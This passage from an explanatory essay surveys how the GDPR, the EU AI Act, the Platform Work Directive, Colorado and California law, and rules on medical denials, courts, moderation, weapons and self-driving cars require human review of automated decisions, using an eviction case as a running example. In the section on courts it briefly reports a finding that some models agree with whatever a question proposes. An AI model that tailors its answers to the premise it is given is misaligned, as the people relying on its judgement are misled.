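| Nobody looks, and the software files | Unlawful, since no exception fits and the file contains health data | Unlawful because of the health data |
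| The landlord approves sixty files unread | Unlawful for the same reasons | Unlawful for the same reason |
| A manager checks one file in ten, and hers is not among them | Unlawful in her case | Unlawful in her case |
| A manager reads her messages and is free to grant more time | Article 22 does not apply | Articles 22A to 22D do not apply |

The rule on health data protects her, but it also gives the landlord an incentive to keep her illness out of the decision. The vendor could remove every reference to illness from the messages before they reach the model. In the UK, that might make the automated refusal lawful, but it would also remove the best reason for giving her more time. Even if the references stayed in, the landlord might argue that the decision was not based on her health, because the model's stated reason was only the broken promise. On that argument, a model that ignored illness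 would be easier to use lawfully than one that took it into account. A regulator should be sceptical, since a model's stated reason does not prove that the rest of the message had no influence.

The ICO's treatment of fixed rules creates a similar problem. The landlord asked the model to judge what tenants deserve, which clearly requires a decision. If the landlord had told the software to file against everyone two months in arrears, the ICO might say the landlord had made the decision in advance. The tenant would face the same filing, with no consideration of her illness or her offer to repay, and might have no right to a review under Articles 22A to 22D.

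Meaningful human involvement before the decision also leaves the tenant with fewer rights. Suppose the manager, with the necessary training and authority, reads her file at half past eight and refuses her. The decision is no longer solely automated, so she loses the specific rights to obtain human intervention and contest it. She could still ask for a copy of her data and have factual errors corrected, but neither law would require the manager to hear from her before filing.

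## What do the newer AI laws add?

Much in data protection law depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision. It does less to ensure that the vendor built software a person could sensibly check, or that anyone could prove the manager read the tenant's file. The EU's AI Act deals mainly with the vendor, and Colorado's new law partly addresses the problem of proof. An EU directive on platform work is stricter than either because it requires a person to make certain decisions in the first place.

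### What the vendor has to build

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main human oversight duties to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk fields includes hiring and managing workers, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, but not private renting. The landlord's software might still count as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness, and deciding whether to trust a promise to repay is close to that. But the landlord asked it what tenants deserve, so the vendor could fairly argue that the strictest duties don't apply.

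A public body would find it much harder to avoid these requirements. Suppose a city housing office uses the same model to decide which tenants in arrears qualify for emergency rent help. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the official text as of 27 July 2026, requires the provider to design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Their oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. These safeguards must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

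The provider also has to supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
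- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A screen that shows only "refuse" and a confirm button would fail most of these requirements. The housing officer would probably need to see the tenant's own messages and the model's reason, and to have a way to grant help. If the vendor knows that the model's verdict changes when software retells a tenant's story in the third person, the officer should know about that limitation.

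But Article 14 requires oversight to be possible without requiring the officer to open any particular tenant's file. One competent person watching a dashboard of 10,000 decisions might be enough, if the regulator accepted that as proportionate. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a serious decision about them, but no right to a new decision.

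The reference to automation bias is also weaker than it looks. A vendor could try to meet it with a warning on the login page, and an officer who knows about the bias can still rely too much on the system when tired.

### Two people for a face

Article 14 sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

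Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the same blurred image misleads them both, the figure could stay close to 20%. The word "separately" therefore matters, because a checker who has already seen a colleague's confirmation may add very little. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system.

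If lawmakers consider the two-person check disproportionate, EU or national law can drop it in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

This is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to check individual outputs, and they check a fact, which is whether two images show the same person. Article 14 does not require anyone to review an AI's decision about whether a tenant deserves help. The AI Act therefore does not guarantee human judgement on moral questions. Legislators may have had a sensible reason for this, because a second look most obviously improves a decision when there is a right answer to find.

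### Who oversees, and from when

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the housing office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority is probably the easiest of these to grant on paper and withhold in practice. If officers have to justify every override to a manager but never have to justify agreeing with the model, most will learn to agree with it.

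None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the fields on the Act's list. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which it adopted separately from the data protection changes still under negotiation. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

The delay arose because the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for writing the EU's official technical standards, and the Commission missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. National authorities have filled some of the gap, and the Spanish AI agency AESIA has produced a guide that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. But following a national guide does not give a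 provider that presumption.

### Would inconsistent verdicts breach the Act?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them. These could easily include a model refusing a tenant because of how a program rewrote her message.

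The accuracy requirement is hard to apply where more than one answer is reasonable. The provider has to declare how accurate the system is and which metrics it used. The provider could report how often the model agrees with a panel of experienced housing officers, but the officers might disagree with each other as much as Partridge and Eldridge's judges did.

The robustness requirement is more promising, because a regulator can measure the flip rate without knowing the right verdict. The text covers inconsistencies that come from interaction with people, and a tenant's choice of words is an obvious example, even though a vendor's lawyer would have decent arguments against this reading. The lawyer could say that the drafters had technical faults in mind, such as corrupted data, that a model which flips 10% of its verdicts every month is performing consistently at that level, and that "appropriate"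 sets no maximum flip rate.

A vendor would probably be in breach if it never tested whether rewording a case changes the system's answer, or if it found that this happens often and didn't disclose it. It would probably not be in breach if it measured the problem, reduced it and disclosed what remained. The regulator should ask how often answers change in close cases as well as on average. The duty is not yet in force, so no court can have settled the matter.

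Even a clear breach might not help the tenant directly. Article 15 governs the design of the system, so the more favourable decision her neighbour received would be evidence against the product but would not entitle her to the same one. She could complain to the authority that supervises the market, which could make the vendor fix the model for everyone.

### Suspending a platform worker

The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, is narrower but much stricter. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, and its rules on automated decisions protect them whether or not they count as employees. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for contracts or consent.

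This rule would make even a short automatic hold on a driver's account unlawful, although that was the practice Uber had the best reason to defend. Platforms would need someone on duty at all hours with the power to suspend an account, in case a passenger reports a drunk driver at two in the morning. A company of Uber's size can afford night staff, but a small delivery app may struggle to.

The directive also provides for review after a decision has been made. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that software made or supported, and for a human contact to discuss it with. When a platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks, much less than the six years that the Uber case took. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it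 or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Platforms must have enough staff for this work with the competence and authority to override the software, and may not punish those staff for doing so. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps such as changing the system or switching it off.

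The directive's weak point is that it requires a person to "take" the decision without saying how much that person has to do. A clerk who confirms forty suspensions in five minutes has arguably taken all forty. A court would probably require more, given the directive's purpose, and the duty to give written reasons should make it riskier to approve decisions without reviewing them.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline has to rely on existing national law. The courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

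### Colorado's presumption

Colorado lets software make decisions but gives the people affected rights afterwards. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in fields including employment, lending, insurance, public benefits and home leases. It replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. When software "materially influences" a decision with a bad outcome for someone, the deployer must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then ask for meaningful human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

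Under the statute, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it, and must not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also consider any available, relevant primary evidence. This is better for the tenant than the British regulator's draft criteria, which focus on the data and factors behind the decision. Someone reviewing her case would have to read her messages as well as the software's note about them.

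The right to correct errors is narrower, covering inaccurate personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the ledger wrongly shows a missed payment, the landlord must let her correct it. But she cannot demand a correction if the model rates her promise as deserving little trust. Human review therefore matters more than the right to correction when the decision is a moral one.

Under Colorado's law, software materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This threshold is much lower than the EU's. Colorado's law can still apply when a manager makes the final decision, whereas in the EU a manager's real involvement takes the case outside Article 22.

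The state's rules make that the starting assumption. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter about recruitment, describes the version that the Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026. If software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a job applicant, and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it had a material influence. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided:

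- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information besides the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out that review;
- had the relevant expertise.

In the rules' example, a hiring manager interviews every candidate, reads their work samples and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on the list cannot. The statute defines material influence the same way for housing, so the presumption probably covers landlords too. A landlord who approved sixty files in ten minutes, or one every ten seconds, would have little chance of showing that this was enough time.

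The rebuttal somewhat overstates the manager's independence in close cases, where a small influence matters most. A manager can read the whole file carefully and still lean towards refusal because the model recommended it. Independent work shows that the manager could have reached the decision without the model, but it doesn't show that the model made no difference.

An employer can also cite a decision that went against the software's output as evidence of independence. This is sensible evidence, but it might tempt a company to reject a few recommendations just for its records. A better response would be to make people decide before they see the score. That would avoid the presumption, which applies only when someone sees the output before or during the decision.

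The presumption was controversial from the start. The August draft offered two versions, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption was to rebut, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). The technology trade group CCIA (2026) had already complained that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's and could discourage innovation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

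Business groups also objected to the timetable. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The Attorney General had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw's objection is reasonable, because six weeks is very little time to train reviewers and start keeping records, but the statute had set out the basic right to review months earlier.

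### What Colorado leaves out

The Colorado law does not cover several kinds of moral decision. It excludes content moderation, so it would not have helped Camille Hanson when Meta accused her of fraud. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, although a finding of fraud is a judgement of blame. Legislators may have feared that explanations would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection, but the exclusion also removes the law's protection from honest people.

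The law also excludes tools that a person uses only to summarise or organise information for human review. A summary that leaves out the tenant's apology could therefore settle her case, even without a score or recommendation, and not count as automated decision-making. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, models often changed their verdicts when the researchers changed a story's point of view, though a manager may not react as strongly as a model.

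The software's refusal of the tenant fits better, because the model's output determines the outcome and the lease of a home is on the list. The landlord might argue that she suffers no "adverse outcome" until a court ends the tenancy. A regulator could answer that starting proceedings is an action about her lease and puts her access to the flat at risk. That answer seems to fit the law's purpose, but the definition requires a decision that denies, ends or materially restricts access, and a filing alone does none of these.

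If she does qualify, she should learn a good deal about the decision. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the department later revised, would have required the landlord to describe the roles of the software and any human reviewer, and to give specific reasons for the outcome. Citing internal policy would not have been enough. If the software had inferred that she was unreliable, the notice would have had to identify that inference and the data behind it. She would have seen that a date she missed two years ago had counted against her, and could have responded with the hospital letter.

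The timing is less helpful. Staney reports that the deployer has 45 days to complete a human review under the adopted rules. If the notice arrives on day 30 and she requests a review at once, she may wait until day 75 for an answer. The software files at nine on the first morning, and the statute doesn't require the landlord to hold off in the meantime.

The rules also forbid AI to assist in the human review. This prevents AI from handling appeals against AI decisions, which Meta's users complain about. But it may also stop a reviewer from running several versions of the tenant's story through the model to see whether the verdict changes. A ban on letting AI decide the review would have been enough to prevent AI-run appeals.

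### California's two tests

California approaches the same problem through its privacy and employment laws. New privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business decides without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the software's output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

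The phrase "any other relevant information" is valuable because a manager who looked only at the clocking-in data, as in the British regulator's example of the late employee, would have a weaker claim to have been involved. But the rules no longer apply once a manager passes the test, even one who has followed the software in every case for a year.

Where the rules do apply, the business must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. The business can choose which of the two to offer. An opt-out is unusual because it gets someone a human decision before anything has gone wrong. For example, a tenant who doubted that a program would understand her illness could ask for a person to decide from the start.

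The rules would not help this tenant, though. They cover businesses that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A landlord renting out 50 flats at $2,000 a month each takes in $1.2 million a year. Colorado's law has no such thresholds and also covers nonprofits.

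From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output. This is more demanding than a signature, because corroboration requires some evidence from outside the system, so a manager could not corroborate a fraud alert by rereading it.

However, corroboration works best for facts. Suppose the software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for leaving her post eleven times in a week, and door records and a supervisor confirm that she did. The output is well corroborated, but nobody has asked whether she was ill or whether dismissal is fair. The word "corroborate" could be read broadly enough to require these questions, but its ordinary meaning does not require them.

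The law also gives employers a reason to call the software's recommendation one factor among several, because that description avoids both the ban on sole reliance and the duty that comes with primary reliance. Whether the description is true will often depend on what a manager was thinking, so the burden of proof matters.

### Who has to prove that the review was real?

The person affected rarely has evidence of how the review was done. The tenant cannot see how long the manager kept her file open, what else was on the screen, or how often that manager disagrees with the model. The landlord can find all of this in the software's logs, and the laws differ in how much of it they require the deployer to produce.

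| Law | What a person has to do | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system, and personally check only biometric matches | The provider documents the design before sale, and the deployer has to assign suitable people |
| Platform Work Directive | Make every decision to suspend or dismiss, and answer requests for review | The platform gives written reasons, and a court can order it to disclose evidence |
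| Colorado SB 26-189 | Review a bad outcome on request, where commercially reasonable | The deployer has to rebut the presumption that the software influenced the decision |
| California privacy rules | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, and be able to change the decision | Normally, whoever alleges a breach |
| California SB 947 | Corroborate the output when the employer relies on it primarily | Normally, whoever alleges a breach |

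The AI Act puts much of the paperwork on the provider, which assesses its own system in most of the listed fields. That paperwork can show that an officer was able to override the model, but not that anyone considered doing so in a particular case.

Colorado's law comes closest to solving the problem, but its presumption determines only whether the law applies. An employer that rebuts the presumption does not have to explain the decision or offer a review. If the presumption stands and the employer carries out a sham review, the Attorney General would still normally have to prove that the reviewer defaulted to the software. The duty to keep records for three years should make that easier to prove.

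Putting the burden on the deployer is reasonable, since the deployer holds the evidence and chose the software. It will sometimes be unfair to a small landlord who reads every file carefully but writes nothing down. It will also produce some worthless records, because a vendor can easily add a button that inserts "I considered the tenant's circumstances" into every file. Logs of what the reviewer opened, and for how long, are harder to fake and cost the landlord almost nothing.

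A favourable burden of proof helps only if somebody brings a case, and under Colorado's act only the Attorney General can, not the tenant. The Attorney General must usually first give the deployer 60 days to fix the violation, if a fix is possible. Enforcement is also on hold. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and Staney adds that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. When enforcement does begin, the state will have few people to do it. For the first financial year, legislators gave the Attorney General's department $46,190, assuming the new law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

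## Which moral decisions does the law reserve for people?

Most of the laws described so far apply according to how seriously a decision affects someone or the field in which a company uses the software. In a few fields, lawmakers have instead named specific decisions that a person must make, such as suspending a driver under the Platform Work Directive. The clearest examples are refusals of medical care and court judgments. The rules on online speech and weapons are looser. Germany set moral limits in advance for self-driving cars, whose decisions nobody could review in time.

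### Refusing medical care

Before an American health insurer pays for a treatment, it often checks whether the patient needs it, a process known as utilization review. Many of the questions in these reviews are purely clinical, but others are partly moral, such as whether a small chance of pain relief justifies an expensive operation.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also bars software from delaying care on grounds of medical necessity, so an insurer cannot avoid the rule by leaving a request undecided.

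Insurers may still use AI in the rest of the process. According to *California SB 1120* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the software must follow clinical criteria, must not discriminate, and must be transparent and open to audit. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* describes the law as reserving every decision about medical necessity for a professional. But the bill restricts only who may refuse or change requests, and it lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve them. This makes sense because an approval gives the patient what the doctor asked for, and the insurer has a financial reason to look for mistaken approvals.

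Supporters gave two reasons for the bill. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote it, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history or needs, according to the Mountain View Voice. In a statement on the California Senate website, the president of the California Medical Association said that AI should never replace a physician's "expertise and compassion". Becker's argument would become weaker if software got better at reading medical records, but the appeal to compassion would not. Yet the law does little to ensure compassion, because the clinician who refuses the request usually works for the insurer and may never speak to the patient.

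Requiring a licensed doctor does not guarantee a careful review either. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payments to doctors. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so this practice would probably breach SB 1120. A doctor who spent two minutes on each file, with the software's recommendation at the top of the screen, would be much harder to fault.

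California's regulators can fine a health plan for each failure to comply, and a wilful violation of the state's health plan law is a crime. Patients may benefit more from the state's independent medical review, in which outside doctors can overturn a refusal. But many employers fund their staff's health plans themselves, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

Other states have similar laws with different wording. Nebraska forbids insurers to make AI the "sole basis" of a refusal, so one based mostly on the software may be lawful if a reviewer adds something. Texas forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The Texas wording is the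 strictest on paper, but Arizona's may work better in practice because it describes what the doctor has to do, and a program's contribution to a doctor's decision is hard to measure.

### Judging a case

The AI Act classifies software as high-risk if courts use it to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. A recital adds that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". Software for clerical tasks, such as removing names from published judgments, is not high-risk.

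The recital cannot impose a duty by itself, so no regulator could fine a court for ignoring it. Article 14 only requires the provider to make oversight possible. A litigant who found that software had decided the case would have to appeal, probably relying on the right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, which is much older than the Act.

Colombia's Constitutional Court has held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. The case concerned a January 2023 ruling by a judge in Cartagena on whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's therapy. The ruling included the judge's questions to ChatGPT, one of which was whether an autistic minor is exempt from such fees. ChatGPT answered yes. In judgment T-323 of August 2024, the Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting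 ChatGPT. It also ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines. If a judge let a program decide a case, the losing party could challenge the judgment as a breach of due process.

The Court had good reason to care whether a judge decided before consulting a program, since a program cannot sway a judge who has already decided. But outsiders can rarely verify this, and a judge could present a program's idea as their own. Consulting a model afterwards is also a weak check if the judge asks a yes–no question that proposes the answer, because Huang found that some models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes.

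In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court similarly told courts that AI may not decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and that judges may use its output only for reference. Because the rule covers future AI too, it cannot depend on the claim that AI makes mistakes. It fits better with Tasioulas's argument that a judge should live under the same law as the defendant, although the Chinese court may also have wanted to be able to hold a particular judge responsible.

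### Complaints about removed posts

Large platforms deal with too many posts for people to judge each one before removing it. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore lets software remove posts and suspend accounts, and requires human involvement only when a user complains. Article 20, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means (paragraph 6). If a complaint shows that the user's conduct did not warrant the platform's decision, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. It must also give reasons and tell the user about out-of-court dispute settlement.

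What the staff have to do is unclear. An analysis in Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording of paragraph 6 leaves room for people to supervise at a higher level, though it seems at first to require a moderator to review each complaint. One recital describes complaint systems as "subject to human review where automated means are used", which could mean review of the system or of each complaint. The ban on purely automated decisions counts against the looser reading, because if nobody looks at a complaint, software alone seems to have decided it.

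Which decisions the law reserves for people makes a large difference to the cost of moderation. If a platform receives 100,000 complaints a day and a moderator spends two minutes on each, the work takes about 3,300 hours a day, or more than 400 eight-hour shifts. The largest companies can afford this, but two minutes is not long to decide whether someone used a slur to insult a person or to quote an insult they had received. *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* (Enarsson, 2025) finds that EU moderation rules effectively require a mix of automation and human oversight, but rarely state that people are needed to understand context.

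Regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. The user can also go to court or to a certified dispute body, although that body's decision does not bind the platform. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or submit evidence. This matters at least as much as whether a person reads the complaint, because even a careful moderator cannot consider an explanation that the user could not submit. Article 20 would have entitled a user in Camille Hanson's position to an appeal under qualified supervision, but perhaps not to one that a person read.

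### Using lethal force

The US Department of Defense has had a policy since 2012 on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), an update of that policy, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive does not require a person to approve each target. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy tanks in a ten-square-kilometre area over the next hour, after checking that no civilians are there. The drones choose which tanks to attack, but the commander has judged the kind of target, the place and the time. Whether that is enough judgement depends on how much could change within the hour, such as refugees entering the area.

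The directive also requires realistic testing. People who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to a US Department of Defense release. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In another Department of Defense account, a defence official described the 2023 update as "a clarification, not a major change". The update kept the phrase about human judgement, which has been central to the American position at the United Nations, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2023).

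Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the phrase recognises the value of human judgement, but criticises the department for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text.

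A single fixed level of human control would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others, which is a reasonable defence of the directive's vagueness, but the directive could have set different levels for different uses. A ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and its crew could die if someone had to approve each interception, whereas an attack on a building can usually wait for a decision. As written, the directive makes a breach very hard to prove, because an officer can argue that almost any level was appropriate. It is also an internal policy, so the department can refuse to field a weapon or discipline an officer, but the family of someone killed by mistake could not sue under it. They would have to rely on the law of war, which applies with or without the directive.

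Governments have not agreed on an international rule. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The talks took place under a weapons convention ratified by 128 countries, which works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), and activists also blamed the United States for weakening the text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement".

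The United States and China seemed to go further that same week, but only in spoken remarks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the commitment from Bessent, who first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

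A rule requiring human involvement in every military decision would bar a drone from choosing a tank as a target on its own. If the rule covered only the launch of a major operation, a president could order an invasion and leave every later choice of target to software.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains neither version. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention weapons or military decisions. The account does not report any reply by Trump on the subject. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules on the day of the meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained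 how the agreement on military decisions would work.

By contrast, when Xi met President Biden in November 2024, the White House stated in writing that both leaders wanted people to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower and had no means of enforcement, but each government could quote it to the other. The 2026 agreement is unwritten, so nobody can say what would violate it, but it may still have some value if it reflects what both militaries already intend to do.

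### When there is no time to ask

A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so if a cyclist falls ten metres ahead, the car will reach the cyclist before a remote supervisor has read an alert. Requiring human review could not help in such a case, so lawmakers can only decide beforehand what the car may take into account.

A German ethics commission issued guidelines for self-driving cars in 2017. The law professor Eric Hilgendorf chaired its working group on unavoidable harm. According to the World Economic Forum's *Germany has developed a set of ethical guidelines for self-driving cars* (2017), the guidelines require a car to put human life before animals and property and to do the least harm it can. If it cannot avoid hitting someone, it may not choose between people by age, gender, race or disability.

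The commission held that a true choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for programmers to settle it beyond ethical doubt. It also opposed offsetting victims against each other, but accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable.

One way to reconcile those last two positions, which may look contradictory, is to ask who bears the risk, and when. If a braking system halves everyone's chance of dying on the road, each person has a reason to want it, even though it will not save everyone. A pedestrian on the pavement has no such reason to accept a car that swerves into them to spare three passengers. The distinction is harder to maintain once the rule is in the software, because a general instruction to minimise injuries will sometimes make the car swerve into the pedestrian.

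Germany turned part of this into law with its Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since 28 July 2021. Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that the Act allows driverless vehicles in defined areas as long as a person serves as "Technical Supervisor" and can intervene in an emergency. This person can switch the vehicle off or, when it has stopped and there is time to think, approve a manoeuvre such as driving around a blocked lane. For collisions, the Act instead regulates the design of the car's accident-avoidance system, which must give human life the highest priority and, if it cannot avoid endangering someone, may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

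According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, German law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments, such as comparing how many people are at risk, so a manufacturer may be free to program a car to endanger one person to spare five. The German constitutional court's ruling on hijacked aircraft suggests that the state could not require this, but it does not clearly settle what a manufacturer may program.

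Even the ban on personal characteristics needs careful interpretation. A car should recognise children and slow down near them because they are more likely to run into the road. This uses their age to predict movement, without treating their lives as worth more. Engineers can test for the difference by running simulated collisions that vary only in who is standing where. A manufacturer needs an operating permit from Germany's motor transport authority, which can refuse or withdraw it if the system breaks the rules. The authority can therefore act before anyone is hurt, whereas a court or a medical reviewer usually sees a decision only after it is made.

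### Why lawmakers chose these decisions

The severity of a decision's consequences does not explain well whether the law reserves it for people. A European user whose holiday photo is wrongly deleted is entitled to an appeal under qualified supervision, but none of these laws gives a tenant facing an eviction filing a specific right to a human decision-maker. Moral difficulty explains even less, since many refusals of medical care depend mainly on clinical facts.

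The strictest rules seem to protect decisions that already belonged to a profession. Doctors and judges had licences or offices, duties that predate AI, and bodies that could discipline them, so lawmakers could name who must decide without creating a new role. The professions also stood to benefit. The California Medical Association campaigned for SB 1120 out of concern for patients, but the law also protects physicians' authority. Content moderators have no comparable standing, which may be one reason why Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act mentions only qualified staff and leaves their task vague.

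Each field also has a fairly easy-to-identify event that triggers the duty, such as a denied request, a judgment or a complaint. Lawmakers also responded to public alarm. The Mountain View Voice notes that UnitedHealthcare and other insurers faced class actions and critical press coverage over their use of AI to deny claims.

Weapons are the exception, because the rules are weak even though few decisions are graver and military command is a very old profession. This is mainly because the governments that would have to obey the rules also write them. California could regulate insurers against their wishes, but a weapons treaty binds Russia or the United States only if they consent to it.

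Unlike doctors, landlords need no special training in most places, and no professional body disciplines a landlord who refuses a tenant extra time without reading the file. But an eviction filing is as easy to identify as a refused operation, and a person has time to review it before the software files, so the reason for setting only advance limits on self-driving cars does not apply. A legislature could follow California's approach to health insurance by letting software grant a tenant more time but requiring a person to refuse it. Landlords would fairly object that they would bear the cost of undeserved extensions, and that a small landlord, unlike an insurer, may have no staff available to catch those mistakes.

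## What should apply to moral advice from chatbots and to AI agents?

The laws on medical refusals, court judgments and removed posts apply when an organisation decides something about a person. In most of the experiments on inconsistency, researchers asked a model to judge a quarrel or dilemma, much as a person would ask for advice. So most of the evidence that AI moral judgements are unreliable concerns a use of AI that the laws requiring human review barely cover.

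Suppose Maya learns that her friend Tom is drawing sick pay while working a second job. She asks a chatbot whether to report him, and it tells her to. If she does, Tom may lose his job. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't protect him, because Maya made the decision and the chatbot only advised her. Personal advice isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk fields either. Tom would have rights against his employer if it let software dismiss him, but he has none over the chatbot's advice, which he may never hear about.

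The tenant's case could fall into the same gap if the landlord asked an ordinary chatbot what to do instead of using the letting software. EU law would treat the refusal as a human decision as long as the landlord weighed the chatbot's answer and made up their own mind.

### Does the advice change anyone's mind?

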